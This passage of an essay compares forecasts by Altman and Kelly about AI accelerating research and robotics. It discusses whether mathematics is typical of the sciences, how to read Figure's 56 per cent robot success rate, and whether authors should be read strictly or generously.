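| Intelligence is only one factor in progress | Experiments still set the pace when thinking is cheap | AI can't find much quicker experiments | Breakthroughs mostly in mathematics, robots short of data | Strengthened | A slow field, such as ageing, suddenly speeding up |

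### Where careful readers could still disagree

Two people could accept every entry in the table and still expect very different futures, mainly because they disagree about whether mathematics is typical of the sciences. Altman imagines a decade's research done in a year. One reader may think other sciences will follow mathematics once AI designs better experiments and simulations. Another may think mathematics went first because it needs no experiments, and that biology will remain slow. More proofs can't settle this disagreement, but a few years of laboratory results might.

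An optimist and a pessimist could also read Figure's 56 per cent success rate in opposite ways. The optimist will notice that it was 9 per cent without the recordings of human behaviour, and that it rose predictably as Figure added more of them. The pessimist will remember that self-driving cars could manage most journeys long before anybody trusted them with every journey. They disagree about whether the last few per cent of reliability will come from more data or from something nobody has found yet. We can't settle that with robots that succeed 56 per cent of the time, because they haven't reached the difficult part.

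Readers also differ in how strictly they hold an author to the words. A strict reader gives Altman no credit for saying that robots "may" arrive, while a generous one credits him for getting the order right, with agents first, then insights, then robots. A generous reader also takes Kelly's real view to be the one later in his essay, where he calls the phrase "smarter than humans" misleading, which is much easier to defend than calling it meaningless. Strict reading makes different authors easier to compare, but generous reading may be better for finding out whether either of them had noticed something true.
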